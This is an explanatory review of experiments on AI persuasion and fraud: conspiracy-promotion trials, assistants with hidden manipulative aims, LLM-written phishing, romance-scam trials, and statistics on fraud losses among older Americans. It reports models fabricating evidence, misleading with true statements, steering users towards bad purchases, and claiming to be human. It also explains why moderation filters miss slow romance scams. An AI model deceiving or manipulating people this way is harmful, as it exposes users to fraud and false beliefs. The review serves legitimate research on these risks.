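Experiments on one topic may not predict results on another. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Participants then decided whether to commit real money in line with their final view. The model's effects differed between topics and between countries. Claude's 15-point effect on quiz accuracy therefore can't serve as even a rough estimate for medical or financial advice.

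## False claims, hidden aims and hidden identity

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of deceptive persuasion than quiz questions because people often care about them and already know some of the arguments. Psychologists first used language models to persuade people to give up such theories, and later tested whether similar conversations could increase belief in them.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

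In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. They expected the model to succeed where earlier corrections had failed, because it could draw on a lot of information to answer the specific evidence each believer found convincing. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied newer theories in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, and Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that the chatbot also worked on theories still emerging.

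*Science* has since published an expression of concern about the 2024 paper, which warns readers of a problem but does not retract the work. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset contained extra rows from a coding error, and that the analysis did not screen participants exactly as the paper described. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size, but *Science* was still evaluating them when it published the notice. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore seems to hold, though some of the numbers may change.

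*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated their belief again. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

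The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, researchers told the standard version to be truthful, and in the fourth, they compared four newer models. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of supporting claims made by the model while promoting a theory that the software rated false.

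| Model | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

In the first two experiments, the models raised belief about as much as they lowered it on average, although debunking produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

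The experiments had no control group, because people in earlier studies hardly changed their beliefs after chatting with an AI about something unrelated. Comparing the effects of promoting and debunking therefore assumes that belief would have stayed the same without persuasion. If it would have risen by two points, the true effects in the first experiment would be 11.6 points for promoting and 14.1 for debunking, so the experiments could have missed a modest advantage for debunking. The total gap between the two groups, about 26 points in the first experiment, does not depend on this assumption.

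The experiments had no human persuaders either. They show that models can spread false beliefs, but not that they do it better than people. The participants were also undecided, so the results don't show how easily a model could convert a firm sceptic.

Participants in the first experiment rated the model better when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. They found its arguments stronger and its information newer, and their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking. However, the debunking model got better ratings in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, and the paper does not explain the difference.

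The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the conversation, the researchers told everyone in the promoting group that the model might have lied, and a second model rebutted its false claims. On average, belief in the first experiment then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour had risen from 49 to 99 and fell to 10 after the correction. These conditions were close to ideal and would be rare outside a study, since the correction came immediately and the second model had read the whole conversation.

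### Requiring the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory fell by almost two-thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking hardly changed.

The instruction seems to have worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model promoted the theory, but its effect was only 64% of the standard version's. By a rough calculation, each change accounts for about half of the overall drop in effect.

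The comparison is limited because the researchers tested the truthful and standard models in separate experiments and did not randomly assign people between them. Participants in the third experiment were on average about 11 years younger than those in the second, and the researchers did not preregister the third. But debunking worked about as well in both experiments, so a difference between the samples is unlikely to explain the result.

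Even a truthful model made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories. It could mislead them with true statements (paltering), for example by choosing suspicious-sounding facts and leaving out the context that explains them. The standard GPT-4o didn't depend much on falsehoods either. In the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims, it still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as it did on average.

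Results for the newer models also give little sign that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of false claims but raised belief less than Claude Opus 4.6, which had less than half that share. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

An instruction to be truthful protects people only if whoever deploys the model wants it to be truthful. Safeguards that developers build into the model can work even when the person giving the instructions wants it to lie. GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%, so belief in the theory fell. The other three newer models tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. Someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory could have used one of those three,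 or a model with its safeguards removed.

### Whether people notice false claims

People arguing about politics seem to be poor at noticing when a persuader gets facts wrong. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people being persuaded whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that fact-checking software rated inaccurate (r = 0.05). They also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

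The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because mistakes by the software would weaken the correlation. People may also notice falsehoods more easily on subjects they know. In the experiments with physics and probability questions, people who were confident in their answers better resisted false arguments.

False claims seem to persuade as well as true ones. Across 13 conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). If only accurate claims persuaded people, leaving out the inaccurate ones should have improved the prediction. The gap between the two R² values is imprecise because it rests on 13 averages, but in a separate comparison, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

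Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders in the study, and others were much less accurate, so the findings above do not mean that the models were less honest than the humans. A persuadee would have had trouble telling an accurate model from an inaccurate one.

People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, belief rose by more than 20 points on the belief scale. The proportion who would post in favour rose by less than nine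 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs may spread more slowly than the changes in belief would lead us to expect. But nobody published anything in the experiment, and the finding is little reassurance about private decisions, such as whether to take a medicine.

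### Assistants with hidden aims

An assistant can also mislead people about whose interests it serves. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants and three versions of GPT-4o. The first was a neutral assistant told to help the participant. The second had a hidden aim, which was to steer the participant towards a particular bad option. It scored 100 points if it succeeded, 50 if the participant chose a different bad option and nothing if they chose the best one. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. All three received the participant's personality traits from a questionnaire.

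Each participant considered either three financial situations or three emotional ones. In the financial situations, they chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. One option always suited the user's needs and budget. The bad options were a product that probably didn't exist, one with expensive features the user didn't need, and one with a low price that led to continuing fees. The emotional situations were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The best option in these was to deal with the problem actively, and the bad ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

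Participants rated the four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often their preference moved to a bad option or to the best one.

| Situation | Assistant | Moved to a bad option | Switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
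| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim increased moves to a bad option by about 33 percentage points in the financial situations and 30 in the emotional ones. Each group had only about 40 people, and Sabour and colleagues treated each person's three decisions as independent in their significance tests, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But even if each person counted only once, both effects would be larger than the margin of error, which would be about 20 points either way.

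Part of the gap is the benefit of the neutral assistant's helpful advice. Every participant talked to one of the three versions, so the gap does not measure how much worse off people were than if they had used no assistant. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody spent money, and the products had no brand names or outside reviews that could have helped people spot a bad one.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to what people chose, so a company that wanted to steer its customers might only need to give its assistant a goal. The assistant that had the list rarely fabricated information, doing so in 3.9% of its replies in the financial situations and 1.9% in the emotional ones. It more often tried to make people feel good about an option or diverted their attention.

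Most people did not seem to realise that the assistant had a hidden aim. In the financial situations, 87% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim described it as helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral assistant. In their comments, 13% of the hidden-aim group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives directly, and more people might have reported suspicions if they had.

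Google DeepMind tested hidden aims on a much larger scale in experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. In the financial part, Akbulut and colleagues told participants they were testing an AI investment platform and had them divide an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable fund and a risky one. The model secretly favoured one fund. Participants could then stake a small bonus on their choice. The control group read cards that also favoured one fund.

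The model beat the cards most clearly in finance, where it changed more people's minds and got more of them to stake their bonus. On public policy, it got more people to agree to sign a petition, but not significantly more to donate. On health, it had no significant advantage in getting people to act. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made its responses dull and repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

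These results only partly support the finding that manipulative tactics add little to a hidden aim. Instructions to manipulate had made no significant difference on public policy, but they gave the model an advantage on some measures in finance and health. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, because people were less likely to move towards the model's view in conversations where it used them. People were more likely to do so when the model made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. These are only correlations, though, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

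Neither study included human persuaders, so neither shows that a model with a hidden aim is better at misleading people than a person with a hidden aim.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

One proposed protection is to label messages written by AI, so that people can treat them with caution. The evidence so far suggests that labels do not make people much harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling has not been found to make AI-generated messages less persuasive. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from experiments by Gallegos and colleagues (2025) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which messages could still persuade people when labelled as AI-generated or possibly biased.

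In conversation, disclosing the use of AI might even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

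This seems to be because people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in its programming. When people disagree with another person, they often want to change that person's mind and have to come up with reasons. In the debates with GPT-4, people tended to become more convinced of the side they were arguing for, so someone who stops arguing may be easier to persuade.

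Those debates could not show whether believing that an opponent is an AI makes people easier to persuade. Tomaino and Jung's experiments are better evidence, because the researchers controlled what people believed about their partner, and both groups talked to the same kind of model. The results suggest that the belief does make people easier to persuade, at least on everyday questions where people may not care much about winning. Tomaino's account omits the size of the effect, and people might argue back harder about abortion or their own savings.

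Tomaino's result may also be compatible with the experiments in which labels made little difference. A label can discourage people from arguing during a conversation, but readers of a single message cannot argue with its author anyway.

This kind of disclosure also tells people that they are talking to an AI, but not what the AI's aim is. Participants in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form had warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate, but their beliefs still moved by more than ten points. Participants in the hidden-aim experiments also thought they were using an AI assistant, and many of them followed its bad advice. A label saying that the assistant earns a commission might do more to protect people. Sabour and colleagues point out that people are already sceptical of advertisers because they know advertisers want to sell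 something. But neither Sabour and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues tested what happens when people learn the assistant's aim.

Disclosure should matter more when the persuasion depends on the target believing that the persuader is a person, as when a fraudster's chatbot poses as a lonely widower. People may also want to know whether they are talking to a machine, even if knowing doesn't affect whether they are persuaded. The experiments on labels measured only how much people were persuaded, so they provide little evidence about either reason for disclosure.

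### Training people to resist

Fan and colleagues tried to make people more resistant by teaching them how language models work. In their interactive tutorial, participants play the part of a model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. They also see how a model can learn stereotypes and emotional appeals, and produce a persuasive message of their own. A control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

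Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to Save the Children, to hand over money for no particular reason, or to choose a hotel marked as "featured". The researchers counted someone as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the featured hotel. Across the three tasks, people who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = .045). If half of the control group were persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would be.

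This result is weak evidence. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 would mean no effect. In the same example, the share persuaded after the tutorial could be from about 25% to just under 50%. The study had 274 participants, about 46 for each combination of tutorial and task. The persuasion rate was lower after the tutorial in all three tasks, but the significant result comes from combining them, and asking for a charitable donation has little in common with recommending a hotel. Participants also faced the chatbot soon after the tutorial, so the study does not show whether the effect would last a week.

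It isn't clear why the tutorial would work, either. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who used AI often were harder to persuade and people who trusted it more were easier to persuade. That fits the idea that familiarity with AI helps people resist persuasion, but frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

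Training can also make people resist persuasion that would have been good for them. One of the three tasks was a request to give to a legitimate charity, and a person who refused counted as a success for the tutorial. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity on average ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that asked for money without a reason ($43 against $61). They may have become better at telling the two requests apart, but this comparison includes only the people who agreed to pay, and there were few of them in each group.

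Tools for checking a chatbot's answers may help people be more selective about which ones they trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes experiments by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. People became more sceptical when they had a way to verify the information. Such a tool could have caught many of the invented facts in the conspiracy conversations. It would be less useful against a model that misleads people with true statements, or an assistant that describes each product accurately but recommends the one that pays its owner.

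## Phishing and romance scams: models compared with human fraudsters

Fraud usually combines false claims with a hidden aim and a false identity. Researchers have compared models with people at two forms of fraud, phishing and romance-baiting scams. Phishing needs only one convincing message, and spear phishing tailors that message to one person. In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds a friendship or romance over weeks before steering the victim to a fake investment. The people compared with the models were security researchers, professional writers and university staff, not real criminals.

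### Two small phishing trials

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested four versions of a phishing email on 112 university students who had agreed to receive marketing emails. Every version offered a Starbucks gift card, and each went to about a quarter of the students. GPT-4 wrote the first version. The researchers designed the second using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible and relevant. The third combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad, and the fourth was a phishing email already in circulation.

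*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, with 101 people recruited around universities. This time an automated tool looked up each person online, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them an individual email. In one group, a human could correct the tool's work before the email went out.

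The table shows the share of people who clicked the link. The head counts are the ones that fit the published percentages.

| Who wrote the email | 2023 | 2024 | Clicks in 2024 | 95% CI for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28% | 12% | 3 of 26 | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% | 13 of 24 | 35% to 72% |
| Model alone | 30–44% | 54% | 14 of 26 | 35% to 71% |
| Model with human help | 43–81% | 56% | 14 of 25 | 37% to 73% |

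The 2023 figures are ranges because many students may never have opened the email. The lower figure in each range counts all students, and the higher one leaves out those who neither clicked nor answered a later message. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) gives the midpoints of these ranges, 37% for GPT-4 and 74% for the experts.

In 2023, the experts clearly outperformed GPT-4, leading by 39 percentage points on the lower figures, with a margin of error of about 24 points. But each method produced only one email. Unlike the experts' email, GPT-4's did not name the students' university, so the result may partly reflect one weak email.

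In 2024, the model and the experts did equally well, and both beat the generic email. The tie is very uncertain because each group had only about 25 people, so one more click raises a group's rate by four points. The margin of error on the difference between the model and the experts is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/26 + 1/24)), or about 28 points, so the experts could have been far better or far worse than the model. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 760 people in each group.

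The human baseline was also unusual. The experts wrote one email, an offer of research work that would suit almost any student, and sent it to their whole group. They might have done better by writing to each person separately. A formatting error may also have raised their click rate. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports that the error affected the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails and that 72% of those recipients clicked. That percentage fits 8 clicks among the 11, which leaves 5 among the other 13, or 38%. These numbers are too small to show whether the error made the difference.

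Heiding and colleagues see the two trials as evidence that models got much better at phishing within a year. That is probably true, but the second trial also used a different offer and gave the model more information about each person. About 40% of people in the two AI groups said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

### Larger trials in workplaces

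*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
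| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the models' personalised emails, because it divides by the number sent.)

The human's personalised emails had a click rate about 14 points higher than the models' (interval 5 to 22). A senior security researcher wrote them, spending seven minutes on each recipient and using the same public information as the models. The models were small, with no more than 14 billion parameters, because Czybik and colleagues assumed a criminal who avoids AI companies' services. They expect stronger models to do better, and their informal test with ChatGPT produced better profiles of the recipients. The staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all four click rates.

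Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, while most generic emails went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had such information, and on average about 6% of them clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was a little under twice that.

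The models' personalised emails were not more effective when more public information about the recipient was available. About 12% of people with little or moderate public information clicked, compared with about 6% of those with the most. Emails to the last group reused fewer specific details, and the recipients may also have been warier.

Personal data made models only slightly more persuasive in political conversations, but it may matter more in phishing because the recipient first has to believe the email is meant for them.

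Two other large studies tested emails that were not tailored to individuals. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, sent about 9,000 employees of another university emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. The model's emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals, and better when they referred to current events. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, tested employees of three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and the model's emails sometimes worked better than traditional ones.

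In the larger trials, therefore, models wrote mass phishing emails about as well as people did. For personalised emails, the human did better in the German trial, while the human and the model tied in the 2024 trial. These results may not conflict, since a 14-point lead for the human is well within the 2024 trial's margin of error. If they do, the 2024 trial's stronger model is a likely reason. Neither trial tested a frontier model from 2026.

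Real phishing emails may also be easier for models to beat than ones written by experts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared model-written emails with real spear-phishing emails from an anti-phishing database. Language models acting as judges found personalisation in 8.6% of the real emails and in 75% to 92% of the model-written ones. A model that only matches experts could still be a large improvement for an ordinary criminal, especially when each email costs a few cents.

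### Models inside scam compounds

Romance-baiting takes far more work than phishing. Criminal gangs run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers send messages under threat of violence. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The paper also reports interviews with five victims.

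Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages:

- In the "hook", workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or suspicious.
- In the "line", they build trust over weeks or months, usually as an attractive and successful person with an invented past.
- In the "sinker", senior staff take over and press the victim to put money into a fake investment platform.

In one scam division in Myanmar, about 260 of roughly 300 staff (87%) worked on the first two stages. Most of this work is sending text messages that follow a playbook, so a language model could plausibly do it. The paper's abstract presents the 87% as a share of scam labour in general, but it comes from this one division, and others may be organised differently.

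In 34 interviews from late 2024 and 2025, every scam insider said ChatGPT was used daily. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies to victims. A minority of insiders described early tests of further automation, such as one worker using a model to keep several conversations going at once. Nobody reported a fully automated scam, or even a fully automated trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than models.

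The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the 34 are not a random sample of scam workers. Their accounts are good evidence that some gangs use models routinely, but not of how many do. The accounts also suggest that comparing human scammers with models is somewhat artificial, since the humans may already be sending messages that a model wrote.

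### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person. They recruited volunteers from the first author's university in India and its wider network. Of the 32 who started the main study, 10 withdrew, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, most of them with a university degree.

The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants thought both partners were people, but one was an automated system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for supporting tasks. The human partners came from the same university, did this as part of their jobs, and had six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a plan based on real scams, though the researchers kept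 the conversations platonic.

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about each partner, such as that they could confide in that partner. The researchers averaged several scales into an overall trust score, which was significantly higher for the model (p = 0.007). The model also scored significantly higher on emotional trust and sense of connection, but its lead on reliability and on a scale about trust online was not significant.

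On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 10 (46%) complied with the model's request and 4 (18%) with the human partner's.

Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but it is based on only six people. Because everyone faced both requests, the result of the right test depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If only three did, it gives p = 0.07. The requests also differed, because the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful.

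The evidence on trust is stronger, and participants' behavior during the week supports it. They sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model rather than the human. One called the model "a very good listener", and another found the conversations almost addictive. The model may have gained participants' trust by being more attentive or by always having more to say. Either would fit the evidence from political conversations, where much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write.

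University staff with six hours of training are a weak human baseline. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and a desperate motive to succeed. The trial is evidence that a model can out-persuade trained amateurs over a week, but it does not show that a model would beat an experienced scammer.

During the week, some participants briefly suspected that the model was an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since participants could now reinterpret oddities they had explained away.

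In a separate test, asking the models directly offered no protection. The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to play a human character, then asked them five simple questions, such as whether they were a bot. They asked each model every question 20 times, and no model said it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

### Why filters missed the scam

AI companies offer filters that developers can use to screen messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. For ethical reasons they could not send victims' real conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering the first two stages of the scam. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the generated conversations for realism. The table shows how often each filter flagged at least one message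 in a conversation.

| Type of conversation (250 each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper nevertheless reports a detection rate of zero for romance-baiting, because every flag was a false alarm. In one case, OpenAI's filter flagged affectionate teasing as harassment.

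The filters examined one message at a time. A tax scam contains threats and demands for money, so a single message can reveal it. Early romance-baiting messages contain friendly questions, sympathy and stories about work, which would be harmless from a real friend. They are harmful because of the scammer's purpose in building the friendship, which does not appear in any of these messages.

Only Llama Guard's results support this explanation, because it caught most of the cruder scams but missed the slow one. The other two filters missed every kind of scam. Their developers built them mainly to detect abusive language, so they would probably have failed however quickly the scam moved.

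Phishing should be easier to detect, because the whole deception is in one email. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were, it caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 10%, which would make a filter unusable in a busy office. Ordinary spam filters may catch far fewer phishing emails. In the German trial, the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949.

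Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows a whole conversation and looks for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. This might work for a messaging app that carries the entire scam. It is less promising for the company whose model writes the friendly messages, because 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs between staff. If a human takes over before anyone mentions money, that company may see only the friendly messages.

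### From a click to a loss

Heiding and colleagues wanted to estimate how profitable phishing is, but found no credible estimates of how often a click leads to a payoff for the criminal. They used marketing figures instead, which show that between 0.6% and 7.9% of visitors to a legitimate website become customers, depending on the industry. At those rates, if 1,000 people received the model's emails from the 2024 trial, about 540 would click and between 3 and 43 would lose money. Fraud may not follow the same rates as shopping, so even this wide range is a guess.

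Bethany and colleagues also recorded whether employees entered their login details on the fake page, but their study ended before any loss occurred.

The gap is wider for romance-baiting, where losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Installing a free app is a small favour, and people may do it just to be polite. One victim told Gressel and colleagues about having refused for a long time to invest. The scammer praised this caution, suggested a way to take part with little risk, and began to talk about a future together. The seven-day trial did not test whether a model could overcome that kind of resistance. The gangs leave this stage to their most skilled people.

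The 46% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would lose money. It could be too high, because the stakes were tiny and participants had agreed to talk to their partners every day, whereas most strangers would ignore the first message. But the participants were well educated and probably more used to technology than typical victims, and real scammers look for people who are lonely and trusting and have money, so it could also be too low.

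Ethical rules prevent researchers from closing most of this gap. The ethics board for the romance-baiting trial allowed the deception only because the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging. The researchers limited the trial to a week so that participants would not become too attached, and they checked the messages twice a day for signs of distress. In the German phishing trial, the university required the advance warning. The researchers analysed clicks only for whole groups to protect privacy, so they could not tell whether, for example, older employees clicked more often.

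Other researchers avoid deceiving anyone. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people whether they would open the link in a hypothetical email. This is safer, but people who know they are judging an email may be more careful than they would be on a busy morning. Researchers can also let participants risk a small bonus, as in Google DeepMind's investment experiment, but losing a bonus is very different from losing a pension. No ethics board could approve an experiment in which people might lose their savings to a scammer, so evidence about such losses must come from real cases.

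## Are older adults easier to persuade or defraud?

Real cases show that older Americans lose much more money to fraud than younger ones do. Many people conclude that older adults are easier to fool, but large losses can have other causes. Calling a group "vulnerable" can mean any of four things:

- its members are highly susceptible, so any one attempt is likely to succeed;
- they receive many attempts;
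- they lose a lot when an attempt succeeds;
- they find it hard to recover, either by getting the money back or by replacing it.

A group can be worse off on some of these and better off on others. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person per year | 10 | 20 |
| Susceptibility to each attempt | 2% | 1% |
| Successful frauds per 1,000 people | 200 | 200 |
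| Average loss | $500 | $5,000 |
| Total loss per 1,000 people | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Share recovered within five years | 80% | 20% |
| Lasting loss per 1,000 people | $20,000 | $800,000 |

The older group loses ten times as much money, and its lasting loss is 40 times as large, even though each attempt against an older person is half as likely to succeed. Counting successful frauds wouldn't reveal this difference in susceptibility either, because both groups have 200. Measuring susceptibility requires knowing how many attempts failed, which crime statistics mostly leave out.

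The four things also affect each other. Romance-baiting gangs stop pursuing people who seem poor, so people with savings face more attempts. Criminals also approach people who have already lost money and offer to recover it for a fee, so one loss can lead to another.

### What older Americans report losing

In 2024, Americans aged 60 or over filed over 147,000 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and reported losses of nearly $4.9 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), they filed 37% more complaints in 2025, and their reported losses rose by 59% to $7.7 billion. The table shows the 2025 figures for each age group. The averages are losses divided by complaints, including complaints from people who lost nothing.

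| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

The oldest group has the most complaints partly because it covers more people than any of the ten-year groups. The US has about as many people aged 40 to 59 as people aged 60 or over. Those aged 40 to 59 filed more complaints, about 292,000, but lost less money, about $6.7 billion. The average loss rises with each older age group, without a sudden jump at 60.

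Phishing accounted for almost half of the increase in older adults' complaints since 2024, but all of their phishing complaints together involved only $77 million. Most of the increase in their losses came from fake investments, where losses rose from $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Their average investment complaint involved about $208,000.

People aged 60 or over filed fewer complaints than people in their twenties about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim, but they lost more money. People in their twenties filed 22,061 complaints and lost $7.3 million, or about $330 per complaint. People aged 60 or over filed 6,121 and lost $14.9 million, or about $2,400 per complaint.

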